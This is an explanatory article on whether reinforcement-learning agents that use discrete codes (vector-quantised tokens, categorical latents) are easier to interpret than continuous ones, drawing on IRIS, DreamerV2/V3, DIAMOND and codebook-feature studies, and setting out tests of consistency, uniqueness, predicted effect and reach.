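# Are reinforcement-learning agents easier to interpret when they use discrete codes instead of continuous latents?

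## What is discrete in a discrete agent, and what would count as explaining its decisions?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to choose actions that lead to higher rewards. The agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, takes an action, and gets a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Agents that learn from images are neural networks, which turn each image into an action by doing arithmetic on long lists of real numbers. Reading those numbers does not explain why the agent took a particular action, such as moving left.

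Some agents compress at least part of what they observe, or what they are about to do, into a few symbols from a fixed, learned list. Because symbols recur, a person can collect every occasion on which symbol 37 appeared and look for what those occasions share. People therefore often expect such agents to be easier to understand than agents built on real numbers alone. To test that expectation, we first need to establish which parts of a "discrete" agent really consist of symbols, since the label covers quite different designs. We also need to decide what an interpretation of the symbols must achieve before it explains a decision.

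### One frame of Pong

A single frame from the Atari game Pong shows a ball, two paddles and a score. Shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, in colour, it becomes 12,288 numbers. The agent controls the right-hand paddle. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists six available actions, which are three paddle motions (stay, up, down), each with or without the button that starts play. The agent's policy is the part that maps what it knows at a given moment to one of these actions.

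The frame alone is not enough to choose the action, because a still picture does not show which way the ball is moving. Many agents therefore have a memory called a recurrent state, a continuous vector that the network updates at every time step from its previous value and the new input.

Many agents also contain a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the observation and reward that will follow an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that reinforcement-learning researchers often use the term narrowly, for a learned rule that gives the next state and reward from the current state and action, while the wider literature also applies it to general-purpose simulators that support causal reasoning. The world models in Atari agents fit the narrow sense. An agent can practise inside its world model, which researchers call learning in imagination, and so needs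 less time in the real game.

Predicting thousands of pixel values at every step takes a lot of computation, so many world models compress the frame first. An encoder network turns the frame into a smaller internal representation, called the latent, and a decoder network turns the latent back into a picture. Training the two networks to reproduce the original frame ensures that the latent keeps the information the decoder needs. A latent is continuous if it consists of real numbers, such as 0.7 and 0.2, and discrete if it consists of choices from a finite set, such as "entry 2 of 512".

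### Vector quantisation

The usual method for making a latent discrete comes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017). Along with its other parameters, the network learns a codebook, which is a finite list of vectors called codes. The encoder outputs a vector of real numbers, and the network replaces it with the nearest code. This replacement is called vector quantisation, and the chosen code's position in the list is called the token.

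A codebook of three codes in two dimensions is enough to see it work. Let the encoder output (0.7, 0.2).

| Token | Code | Squared distance from (0.7, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.53 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13 |

The second code is nearest. The token is 2, the decoder receives (1, 0), and the original (0.7, 0.2) goes no further.

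Outputs of (0.99, 0.2) and (0.51, 0.2) would also have produced token 2, so whatever distinguished the frames behind those outputs is lost. Yet (0.49, 0.2), which is almost identical to (0.51, 0.2), produces token 1. The numbering is arbitrary. If an engineer swapped the second and third codes and relabelled the tokens to match, the network would behave the same way. Token 2 is no closer in meaning to token 3 than to token 300, and we can only learn what tokens mean by observing how the network uses them.

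Training minimises a sum of three terms, which *Neural Language of Thought Models* (2024) sets out as

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \|\mathrm{sg}[z_e]-z_q\|_2^2 \;+\; \beta\,\|z_e-\mathrm{sg}[z_q]\|_2^2$$

Here x is the frame, x̂ the decoder's reconstruction, z_e the encoder's output and z_q the code that replaced it. The operator sg, for "stop gradient", tells the training procedure to treat what stands inside the brackets as a fixed constant. (The 2017 paper has a log-likelihood as its first term and prints it without the minus sign that minimisation requires.)

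The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the codebook loss, moves the chosen code towards the encoder's output, so in the example (1, 0) moves towards (0.7, 0.2). The third, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output towards the code, because otherwise the outputs could grow without limit while the codes lagged behind. In the example, both losses equal 0.13 before weighting. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that results hardly varied for values between 0.1 and 2.0. *Generative Models* (2026) describes a common shortcut that skips the codebook loss and sets each code to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it.

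The loss rewards any set of tokens from which the decoder can reconstruct the frame, however the information is divided among the codes. None of its terms requires a code to represent a ball or a paddle.

Training adjusts a neural network using gradients, which measure how the loss would change if a number rose slightly. Changing 0.7 to 0.71 leaves the token at 2, so the gradient through the nearest-code step is zero almost everywhere, and the encoder would learn nothing from the reconstruction term. The straight-through gradient works around this by copying the gradient at the decoder's input to the encoder's output, as though no replacement had taken place. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that this gives the encoder biased gradients but still works.

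Suppose, in the example, that the reconstruction would improve if the decoder's input had a smaller first coordinate and a larger second one. The encoder receives that correction unchanged. If the update moves its output for this frame to (0.4, 0.7), the three squared distances become 0.65, 0.85 and 0.25, and the same frame now gets token 3. Frames switch codes like this throughout training, so a list of what the codes mean applies only to one trained network at one point in its training.

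### Categorical latents

The other discrete design, used by the agent DreamerV2 in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), samples its latent instead of searching for the nearest code. The latent has 32 variables, each of which takes one of 32 classes. For each variable, the encoder outputs 32 probabilities, and the program draws one class according to them. If each drawn class is written as 1 and every other class as 0, the latent is a string of 1,024 binary digits, 32 of which are 1.

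Random sampling has no gradient either, so DreamerV2 uses the straight-through idea again, in one line of code. The program adds the probabilities to the sampled vector, then subtracts a frozen copy of them. If the probabilities are (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and the sample is (0, 1, 0), the result is (0, 1, 0) because the two copies cancel. Gradients flow back through the added probabilities but not through the frozen copy, so the encoder learns as if the probabilities themselves had been passed forward.

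The two designs pose different problems for anyone trying to label the symbols. A vector-quantising encoder in the style of 2017 always gives the same tokens for the same input, whereas a categorical latent is sampled at random. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor agent DreamerV3, which mixes 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into the probabilities so that no class ever becomes impossible. When positions in a vector-quantised frame share one codebook, token 37 stands for the same vector everywhere in the frame, but class 12 of one categorical variable is unrelated to class 12 of another.

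Both designs give the agent too many possible states to tabulate. Thirty-two variables of 32 classes allow 2^160 combinations, and 16 tokens from a codebook of 512 allow 2^144. Interpreting such an agent therefore means interpreting individual codes, or small groups of them, and hoping that they keep their meanings when combined with others.

### From frame to action in IRIS

In *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022) built IRIS for Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of human play. IRIS stands for "Imagination with auto-Regression over an Inner Speech", so the comparison with language dates from the original paper.

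The encoder turns a 64-by-64 colour frame into 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, and the nearest-code step replaces each vector with a token from a codebook of 512. Each token takes 9 bits, so the frame shrinks from 98,304 bits to 144. The tokens form a four-by-four grid, and each one nominally covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. But the encoder's self-attention layers mix information from across the picture, so a token in the corner can depend on a ball in the middle.

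A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, then learns the game's dynamics. It takes in the tokens and actions of up to 20 time steps and outputs probabilities for the next frame's first token. The program samples a token from these probabilities, feeds it back in, and repeats this until the frame has all 16. The transformer also predicts the reward and whether the episode ends. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), which presents a successor to IRIS, describes the autoencoder as building a vocabulary and the transformer as composing it over time. The transformer's inputs and the frames it generates are discrete, but between them are ten layers of real-valued activations. For each token, the transformer looks up a vector of 256 numbers in its own table, rather than using the 512-number code that goes to the decoder. Each token thus has two learned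 vectors, and tokens whose codes are close together in the codebook need not be close together in the transformer's table.

The decoder reconstructs each frame from the tokens, and the policy receives this reconstructed image, not the tokens themselves. The policy is a convolutional network with a recurrent state of 512 real numbers. Micheli and colleagues pass every frame of the real game through the encoder and decoder too, so that the policy always works on the kind of image it trained on in imagination. They suggest that a later version could probably use the world model's internal representations directly.

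When IRIS plays the real game, the transformer does not help choose actions. The autoencoder converts each frame into 16 tokens and redraws the picture from them, and a continuous network with continuous memory then chooses an action from the redrawn picture. The tokens are still a bottleneck, because the policy cannot use anything they leave out. In Alien, the autoencoder often erases the player, switches colours and misplaces rewards when it uses 16 tokens per frame, but it draws the frame properly with 64. We can therefore explain some of the agent's behaviour without knowing what each code means, for example by showing that the policy chose an action from a redrawn frame with no player in it. It is harder to work out what the codes mean and which of them led the agent to move the paddle.

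### From frame to action in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3

The Dreamer agents put the discrete latent much closer to the policy, and put a large continuous vector right next to it. Three steps repeat at every moment:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

The recurrent state h is continuous and depends on its previous value, the previous categorical latent z and the previous action a. The encoder then samples a new z based on h and the current frame x. The policy, which both papers call the actor, takes h and the new z as input and outputs a probability for each action. It does not plan ahead during play. The decoder is there to shape the latents during training, and the policy never receives the images it produces.

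New visual information can enter only through the categorical latent, because the frame appears nowhere else in the three steps. This helps anyone trying to interpret the agent from its codes, but other features of the design make that harder. The latent depends on the recurrent state as well as the frame, so an identical picture can produce different classes after different histories. The recurrent state is also large. The DreamerV3 model that Hafner and colleagues use for Atari has 8,192 recurrent units, and latents with 64 classes each (they call the classes "codes"). Training penalises the latent for departing from what the recurrent state already predicts, which, according to the DreamerV2 paper, encourages the model to reuse information from past steps. The recurrent state may therefore hold a fact, such as the direction of the ball, that is absent from the current classes. Changing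 one latent also affects the next recurrent state, which can carry the edit forward after the latent has been replaced.

### DIAMOND, and the problem of a fair comparison

In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on IRIS, dropped discrete latents, arguing that a compact discrete code can lose small visual details that matter for play. Their agent, DIAMOND, predicts the next frame by diffusion. Its world model starts with an image of random noise and removes the noise in three steps, guided by the preceding frames and actions. The denoising network, a U-Net, narrows the image to a small internal layer and widens it again. A separate network with recurrent memory predicts rewards and episode endings. The policy is a convolutional network with a recurrent state, much like the one in IRIS, and it receives whole frames.

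| Step | IRIS | DreamerV2 and V3 | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame inside the world model | **Discrete**: 16 tokens | **Discrete**: categorical latent | Continuous: pixel values |
| World model's memory | **Discrete**: tokens of past steps | Continuous: recurrent state | Continuous: past frames |
| World model's computation | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous |
| Prediction of the next frame | **Discrete**: tokens | **Discrete**: categorical latent | Continuous: pixel values |
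| What the policy receives | Continuous: redrawn picture | **Discrete** latent with continuous recurrent state | Continuous: frame |
| Policy's own memory | Continuous | None; it relies on the world model's | Continuous |
| Action in Atari | **Discrete** | **Discrete** | **Discrete** |

In all three agents, the policy uses real numbers to compute actions from its input. The "discrete" agents differ from DIAMOND in what that input is, though in IRIS even the input is an image. Some other designs have policies that work on tokens, such as Simulus, which Lu and colleagues describe.

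Comparing IRIS with DIAMOND can't show whether a discrete codebook makes a world model easier to interpret, because the two models differ in far more than discreteness. IRIS uses a transformer over compressed tokens, while DIAMOND uses a diffusion network over pixels. Alonso and colleagues trained both world models on the same 100,000 frames per game and examined the frames each one generated. In Asterix, the IRIS model turned an enemy into a reward and back again from one frame to the next, an error DIAMOND did not make. They regard the two agents' policies as similar enough to credit DIAMOND's better scores to its world model.

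The closest thing to a controlled comparison is an experiment on DreamerV2 in which Hafner and colleagues replaced the categorical latent with a continuous Gaussian one and left the rest of the agent unchanged. The categorical version scored higher on 42 of 55 Atari games, lower on 8, and about the same on 5. This is good evidence about scores, but the experiment did not measure whether a person could read either latent. Hafner and colleagues offer tentative explanations for the result, all about how well categorical variables fit the data, train and generalise.

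### What an explanation has to show

Suppose someone claims that token 37 in a Pong agent means "the ball is approaching the right-hand paddle", and that this is why the paddle moved up. Showing what the token appears to represent takes different evidence from showing what it does. A representation has apparent interpretability when it looks meaningful to a person, or when someone can decode a fact from it. It has causal interpretability when changing it changes the prediction or the action in the way its proposed meaning implies.

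A code can be legible without explaining the agent's decisions. For example, every Pong frame displays the score, so a decoder that must redraw the frame needs the digits, and some code might track the score perfectly. That code would explain nothing about the paddle's movements if the paddle would move the same way whatever the digits were.

Four tests break the claim about token 37 into parts that an experimenter can check.

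1. *Consistency*: the code responds to one thing. In every frame where token 37 occurs, the ball is approaching the right-hand paddle. If half of those frames show an empty stretch of court, the label is wrong.
2. *Uniqueness*: the one thing has one code. Whenever the ball approaches the right-hand paddle, token 37 occurs. If the network sometimes uses 112 or 290 for the same situation, the absence of 37 proves nothing, and editing 37 leaves the other codes free to do its work.
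3. *Predicted effect*: changing the code has the effect its label implies. Put a code for empty court in place of token 37, and the world model should forecast a future without the approaching ball, with the paddles and the score as they were.
4. *Reach*: the effect arrives at the action. After the same replacement, the policy should become less likely to move the paddle up.

The consistency and uniqueness tests come from *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024), which lists both properties as necessary for interpretable codes, along with disentanglement, the separation of different concepts into different codes. Codes that passed both tests would be more or less disentangled, but they would still be only apparently interpretable. Causal interpretability also requires predicted effect for the forecast and reach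 for the action.

Experimenters can run the same tests on a continuous agent by using directions in its latent space in place of codes. A direction corresponds to a fixed weighted sum of the latent vector's numbers, which might, for example, rise as the ball moves right. Experimenters can test whether the direction tracks only one thing, whether other directions track the same thing, and what happens when they shift the vector along that direction. Without this comparison, finding that some codes pass the tests would not show that discrete agents are easier to interpret.

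One of the three tools researchers use to run the tests is a heat map, or saliency map, an image that marks the input regions that most influence a chosen part of a network. Eaton and colleagues make one for each code that an IRIS agent uses in Crafter, a survival game. They use Grad-CAM, which scores pixels from the activations and gradients at a chosen layer. They mask the other codes, crop the frame to the bright regions, and compare the crops that belong to the same code as evidence of how consistently the code is used. A person or a second network still has to judge what the marked region depicts.

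A probe is a small model trained to predict a known fact from a network's internal state. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) records the internal activations of IRIS and DIAMOND on 10,000 frames per game and fits a regression that predicts the ball's true position, taken from the Atari machine's memory, from those activations. Zhang also runs the same probes on an untrained network, on shuffled labels and on raw pixels. The pixel control is needed because if a probe can read the position directly from the pixels, finding it in the activations is not evidence that the network computed it. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but not whether anything downstream uses it.

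An intervention changes an internal state while the network runs and measures what changes downstream. This is simple with tokens. Zhang replaces each of the 16 tokens in an IRIS frame, one at a time, with zeros, an average, or a random code. With a continuous state h, Zhang adds a multiple of the probe's direction, h′ = h + αŵ, where ŵ is the direction and α is the strength of the push. Zhang's main measure is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It captures the size of a change but not its content. A push labelled "ball to the right" could produce a large divergence by moving the ball left or by scrambling the score. A large divergence shows that the network uses the altered state, which is more than a probe can show, but the test of predicted effect also requires comparing the altered forecast with the label.

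Reach is the most demanding of the four, and how an experimenter can test it depends on the agent's architecture. In the Dreamer agents, the policy takes the categorical latent as input, so an edit to the latent can directly affect the next move. In IRIS, the policy takes an image reconstructed from the tokens, so an edited token can affect the move only if it changes that image and the policy responds to the change. An edit inside the IRIS transformer cannot affect the current move in real play, because the policy does not use the transformer there. The transformer's predictions affect the policy only through the imagined games used to train it.

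That indirect influence may be weaker than it sounds. Lu and colleagues froze the world models of five trained agents and trained a new policy entirely inside each one. Pong returns run from −21 to 21. DIAMOND's original policy averaged 19.7 in the real game, while the policy trained in its frozen world model averaged −9.6. For DreamerV3 the figures were −5.5 and −20.9, and its new policies did worse than the originals in 23 of the 26 Atari 100k games. Each agent in the study comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but Pong scores fell for all five agents. The frozen models also produced visible errors, such as balls that disappeared or reversed direction for no reason.

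Lu and colleagues suggest that the world model may mainly provide extra practice close to what the policy already does, continually corrected by fresh play, and their tests partly supported this. Whatever the cause, a policy can play Pong almost perfectly even though the simulator it trained in simulates the ball incorrectly. A code that passes the test of predicted effect changes the simulator's forecast, but it may still have little to do with where the paddle goes next.

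## Why would anyone expect discrete codes to be easier to read?

Writers on vector quantisation often assume that codes are readable. *TopoEvo* (2026), which presents a system for tracing faults in software made of many small services, introduces the technique by stating that turning dense vectors into code indices yields interpretable "tokens". In reinforcement learning, the idea was common enough for Eaton and colleagues to test it in Crafter.

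One might expect discrete codes to be easier to read because a codebook is finite, so a person can list its contents, and because each code is either present or absent. Some discrete latents also form a grid with fixed axes, whereas the axes of a continuous latent can end up in any orientation.

### A list with an end

A person could label every code in a codebook of 512 in about 43 hours, spending five minutes on each to look at the frames assigned to it and write a label. A continuous latent has no finite list to work through, because any of infinitely many directions might carry a meaning. Researchers who want separate concepts from continuous vectors first have to decide where one concept ends and the next begins, often by clustering. A model with a codebook learns those boundaries during training, and *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) proposes this approach as a more scalable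 substitute for clustering.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) shows what codebook entries can look like. In a set of film reviews, the word "entertainment" received code 137 in a negative review and code 73 in a positive one. Of the words assigned to code 137, 91 per cent carried the negative label, and 97 per cent of those assigned to code 73 carried the positive label. Both figures are higher than the overall results. Across the study's datasets, between 60 and 76 per cent of words matched their code's dominant label, compared with a chance level of 50 per cent with two labels and 25 per cent with four.

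### On or off

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) discusses why the values in a continuous latent are hard to interpret. A value of 0.52 might mean that a feature is present at medium strength, or that the network has only moderate evidence for it. A single dimension can also encode two unrelated facts, one in its positive values and one in its negative values, because later layers can easily separate them. And a network can pass on important information through small values that a person would dismiss as noise.

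A code avoids these problems. When it is active, it contributes a fixed vector, and when it is inactive, it contributes exactly zero.

A drawback of discrete codes is that many facts are matters of degree, such as the ball's height in Pong. A codebook can only represent that height by giving different heights different codes or by combining several codes. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a network might spread one feature over several codes or put several features into one code.

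### Axes that stay put

*Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (Friede, Reimers and colleagues, 2023) makes the argument about axes. It concerns disentanglement, which here means that each fact about an image has its own latent variable.

Imagine pictures of a single ball in which only the horizontal position x and the vertical position y vary, and a latent of two numbers. The most readable latent has x as its first number and y as its second, so moving the ball to the right changes the first number only. Now rotate the latent by 45 degrees:

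$$z_1=\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}$$

A ball at (1, 0) now has the latent (0.71, 0.71), and a ball at (0, 1) has (−0.71, 0.71). Moving the ball to the right changes both numbers, and neither has a simple label. The latent still contains as much information as before, because the decoder can undo the rotation before it draws the picture.

Training may do nothing to prevent this. The usual continuous design is the Gaussian variational autoencoder, in which the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each latent number and the program samples a value from that distribution. Besides reconstruction error, the loss contains a penalty for straying from a standard bell curve:

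$$\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\right)$$

If the two variances are equal, rotation leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty depends on the means only through the sum of their squares, which is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), allowing for rounding. The sampling noise is spread equally in all directions, so rotation doesn't change it either. Both latents therefore have the same loss, and training doesn't favor the readable one. Friede and colleagues prove this only for pairs of latent variables with equal variances. They expect such pairs when two facts affect the image about equally, as horizontal and vertical position do.

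In their discrete version, each latent variable takes one of a fixed number of categories spaced evenly along a line, so two variables form a square grid. A 45-degree rotation moves most points off the grid. Only quarter-turns map the grid onto itself, and they just swap or reverse the axes.

The spacing of the points also helps, because a point's nearest neighbours lie along the axes and its diagonal neighbours are at least √2 times as far away. During training, sampling sometimes picks a neighbouring category by accident, which does less damage if that neighbour stands for a similar picture. The most similar pictures are usually those that differ by one small step in one fact, so they tend to end up next to each other along an axis.

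Friede and colleagues trained 50 Gaussian and 50 discrete models on pictures of a circle in varying positions. They ranked the models by the Mutual Information Gap, which measures how much more information the best latent variable for a fact carries about it than the second-best does. Even the top Gaussian models had rotated latents. More than a quarter of the discrete latents were parallel to the axes, which is a clear gain, but many were not, even though there were only two facts to separate.

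They then compared the two designs on six image datasets with known factors such as shape, colour and camera angle, using the same architecture and 300 training runs for each design. Across six measures of disentanglement, the discrete model did better in 31 of the 36 pairings of measure and dataset. Its median Mutual Information Gap was 50 to 336 per cent higher on every dataset except SmallNORB.

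The absolute scores are modest, however. The 336 per cent gain on the dSprites dataset brought the median to 17.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, which implies a Gaussian median of about 4. The plain discrete model's highest median on any dataset was 28.8. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Baykal, Kandemir and Unal, 2024) also reports an advantage for discrete latents, with an extra training term that discourages dependence between the variables.

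These results do not transfer directly to Dreamer or IRIS. Friede and colleagues had to give their categories an order. They point out that in a standard categorical latent, every class is equally far from every other, so there is no particular reason for similar pictures to get neighbouring classes. DreamerV2 uses standard categorical latents, and IRIS uses vector quantisation, which Friede and colleagues did not test.

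*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a grid of codes with an ordinary codebook. On a grid, each dimension has its own short list of values, so shifting one value moves a whole row of codes together. In an ordinary codebook, each code is a separate vector that training can move without moving the others. Even with a grid, Hsu and colleagues needed unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, to disentangle the latents well.

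### A language model with codes inside

The strongest positive evidence is the main experiment in *Codebook Features*. Tamkin and colleagues worked with transformers that predict sequences and text, not with agents. Each transformer layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. The researchers inserted codebooks after these components. Each codebook finds the k codes closest in direction to the component's output and passes on their sum in place of that output. The researchers then trained the whole network further on its original task, with an added loss to keep the chosen codes close to the outputs they replaced.

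They built an artificial task so that they would know in advance what the codes should represent. A machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, jumps at random from each state to one of 10 permitted next states. The transformer receives the state numbers as a stream of single digits and must predict the next digit. It has four layers, and each feedforward block has only 128 output neurons. That is too few for each of the 100 states and each of the 686 combinations of a state and a following digit to have its own neuron.

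With one active code per codebook, many codes in the last three feedforward blocks matched states. For example, code 2543 in one block was active on the 0 of state 40. Tamkin and colleagues measured each code's precision, the share of its activations that fell on its state. They then searched for the neuron with the highest precision, setting its threshold so that it detected the same share of the state's occurrences as the code. Precision averaged 97.1 per cent for the codes and 70.5 per cent for the best neurons.

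In 500 random transitions, they also replaced the active state codes in the feedforward blocks with codes for a different state. The network's prediction moved towards what should follow the new state, and when they swapped codes that represented a state plus a digit, the prediction became almost identical to the new state's. In this network, at least, the codes were consistent and also causally interpretable, since changing them had the effect their labels implied. Uniqueness was weaker, because several blocks carried the same information and swapping the code in only one of them had a much smaller effect.

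The analysed network was easier to read but performed worse. The table shows the percentage of valid transitions in the sequences each version generated. Random guessing would score 10 per cent.

| Where the codebooks are | Active codes per codebook | Codes in each codebook | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96.77% |
| Attention heads only | 1 | 2,000 | 96.39% |
| Attention and feedforward (the network analysed) | 1 | 10,000 | 63.65% |
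| Attention and feedforward | 4 | 2,000 | 76.32% |
| Attention and feedforward | 16 | 20,000 | 91.53% |
| Attention and feedforward | 128 | 20,000 | 95.82% |

With codebooks in both places, the network came close to its original accuracy only when each codebook had 128 codes active at once, so a reader would have to interpret sums of 128 codes.

In the analysed network, the codes also became less specific in later layers, where several states often shared one code. These states tended to have similar successors, so merging them made sense for prediction, but a label such as "state 40" would be wrong for a shared code.

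How the codes are trained also matters. Tamkin and colleagues froze the network in the version with codebooks only on the attention heads, and trained the codebooks to reconstruct its activations without the prediction task. Valid transitions fell from 96.39 to 43.44 per cent. When they froze the network but kept the prediction loss, the figure was 58.48 per cent. These figures measure accuracy, not readability, but they show that codes trained for reconstruction can lose much of what the task needs. The codes in IRIS are also trained for reconstruction, though of frames rather than activations.

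On ordinary text, the results were more mixed. Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months, fire and football, and could steer a model by switching them on. A model trained on Wikipedia articles normally mentioned football in 7.5 per cent of its texts, but in 95 per cent when its football codes replaced all the others in their codebooks. For a set of readable codes, precision was over 30 per cent higher than for the best neurons. But the researchers picked codes that looked readable before writing the text patterns to score them against, which they note may slightly favour the codes. In the larger model, which had 410 million parameters, many codes had no meaning that they could make out. The version they analysed was also less accurate, predicting text about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

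### What later work found

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) accept that the codes often had readable functions and that changing them had predictable effects. But they criticize the evidence as mainly qualitative, and the method for altering the architecture and slowing the model down. The first criticism applies more to the work on text than to the state machine, where the precision scores and the swaps are quantitative. In both cases, though, single neurons are a weak baseline, because researchers usually read continuous networks along directions that combine many neurons.

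*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tests the on-or-off argument more directly. Sparse coders are networks that re-describe a language model's activations using a few active features from a large set. Each active feature normally has a strength, but Quirke and colleagues also trained sparse coders in which every feature was either 0 or 1. A language model then wrote a description of each feature from examples, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active in other text.

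On average, the on-or-off features scored higher than the continuous ones. When the researchers weighted each feature by how often it was active, the continuous features scored slightly higher. The on-or-off coders had developed features that were active very often and that nobody could interpret. In one layer, the most frequent of these features was active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no continuous feature was active on more than 10 per cent. Quirke and colleagues, who call their main result negative, suspect that the uninterpretable information once held in weak activations had moved into these features.

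In one run on a larger language model, however, the on-or-off features scored higher even after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on one test and 0.70 against 0.67 on the other. Which features score higher may depend on the size of the model, but one run is not enough to tell.

Quirke and colleagues also switched off groups of binary features and measured how much worse the language model's predictions became. Switching off the most readable features did more damage, but among the rest, a group's readability score had no relation to its effect. A description can therefore fit a feature well even if the feature has little effect on the output.

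### A short dictionary and a long description

A finite list of codes helps only so much, because codes occur in combinations. An IRIS frame has 2^144 possible combinations, or about 2 × 10^43. A smaller codebook does not necessarily help. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with only 15 codes, but its latent has 512 dimensions with one code in each, which allows about 2^2000 combinations.

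Having many possible combinations doesn't make codes hard to read if each code has a stable meaning, like a word. English allows a vast number of sentences, and a reader can manage with a dictionary. How easily codes can be read therefore depends on how much their meanings change with context. The table shows how many entries a complete dictionary for IRIS would need.

| What a token's meaning depends on | Entries needed |
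|---|---|
| Its code alone | 512 |
| Its code and its position in the frame | 8,192 |
| Its code, its position and one other token | 4,194,304 |
| All 16 tokens together | 2^144 |

At five minutes per entry, the third row would take one person about 40 years, working without a break. IRIS gives some reason to expect such dependence, because its encoder mixes information from across the picture before choosing the tokens.

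*From Points to Spheres* (2025) reports an extreme case in a modified autoencoder. Individual codes produced indistinguishable pictures when fed to the decoder alone, but the right combinations reproduced the original images fairly clearly. The paper describes the codes of standard vector quantisation as meaningful by contrast, so this case shows only that a model can reconstruct images well without meaningful codes.

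*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) defines the description length of an explanation as the number of bits needed to transmit it, counting both the encoded activations and the decoder that reconstructs the originals. The paper is about sparse autoencoders, but the same measure applies to IRIS. A frame's tokens take only 144 bits to send, but the recipient also needs a way to interpret them. The full explanation is short if 512 stable labels are enough for that, but long if it takes the entire decoder network, however few tokens each frame has.

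### Why training can mix facts across codes

The loss for vector quantisation does not tie concepts to codes, so training can settle on codes without stable meanings. Suppose, for example, that frames in a toy version of Pong differ only in whether the ball is on the left or right and whether the paddle is low or high. The latent has two tokens, each of which can be 1 or 2.

| Frame | Separate facts | Mixed facts |
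|---|---|---|
| Ball left, paddle low | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Ball left, paddle high | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Ball right, paddle low | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Ball right, paddle high | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |

In the middle column, the first token gives the ball's side and the second gives the paddle's height. In the right-hand column, the second token is 1 for "left and low" and also for "right and high". A suitable decoder redraws all four frames perfectly from either column, so the reconstruction error is the same.

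A network can shuffle which frame gets which pair of tokens, even though a grid of codes does not rotate like a Gaussian latent. There are 24 ways to assign the four frames to the four pairs, and only 8 give each fact its own token.

The mixed code would also mislead an experimenter who tested it with the ball on only one side. Changing the second token from 1 to 2 raises the paddle when the ball is on the left, which seems to confirm the label "paddle height", but the same change lowers the paddle when the ball is on the right.

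The separate version may still be easier for a real network to learn. Friede and colleagues ordered their categories, and Hsu and colleagues used weight decay, to try to push training toward that version. Some such push is necessary because, as Hsu and colleagues explain, many different sets of independent variables can fit the same data equally well, so the true set cannot be identified from the data alone.

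### Discrete latents came in for performance

Researchers built discrete agents for reasons other than interpretability. Hafner and colleagues introduced categorical latents as one of several modest changes to the earlier Dreamer agent, and together these changes raised its Atari scores to human level. Later researchers have tried to find out why such latents help.

In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) trained world models on different latents in small grid worlds where an agent has to pass through a gap in a wall, or fetch a key and open a door. They compared the states the models predicted over 30 steps with those in the real environment. In the harder worlds, vector-quantised latents gave more accurate models than continuous ones, especially for rare events such as picking up the key. The difference disappeared when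 the world model was large enough.

The researchers then ran a control to separate the information in a latent from its format. Both versions used the same vector-quantising encoder, so they assigned the same tokens to the same frames. The world model used the code vectors, which consist of real numbers, in one version and one-hot vectors, which have a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else, in the other. The one-hot version was far more accurate. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the benefit probably comes from the sparse, binary format rather than from discreteness itself.

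Meyer and colleagues did not measure readability, but the control also shows that good performance is poor evidence that a person can read the tokens. A list of what the tokens mean would be identical for both versions, yet one world model was much better than the other.

Policies showed a similar pattern when the layout of the world kept changing. In the world with the wall, agents earned an average reward of 674 per layout with one-hot latents, 574 with sparse continuous latents and 382 with dense continuous ones. Sparse continuous latents, which aren't discrete, therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement that one-hot latents gave over dense ones.

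Scannell and colleagues studied continuous control, in which an agent moves simulated bodies and robot arms by setting real-valued forces. Their agent needed less experience to learn with discrete latents than with continuous ones, and they attribute part of this gain to sampling the predicted states at random during training. Meyer and colleagues favoured one-hot vectors, but when Scannell and colleagues gave these to the part of the world model that predicts the next state, the agent failed to learn. Code vectors worked best, which they attribute to the codes being ordered, so nearby codes can stand for nearby physical states.

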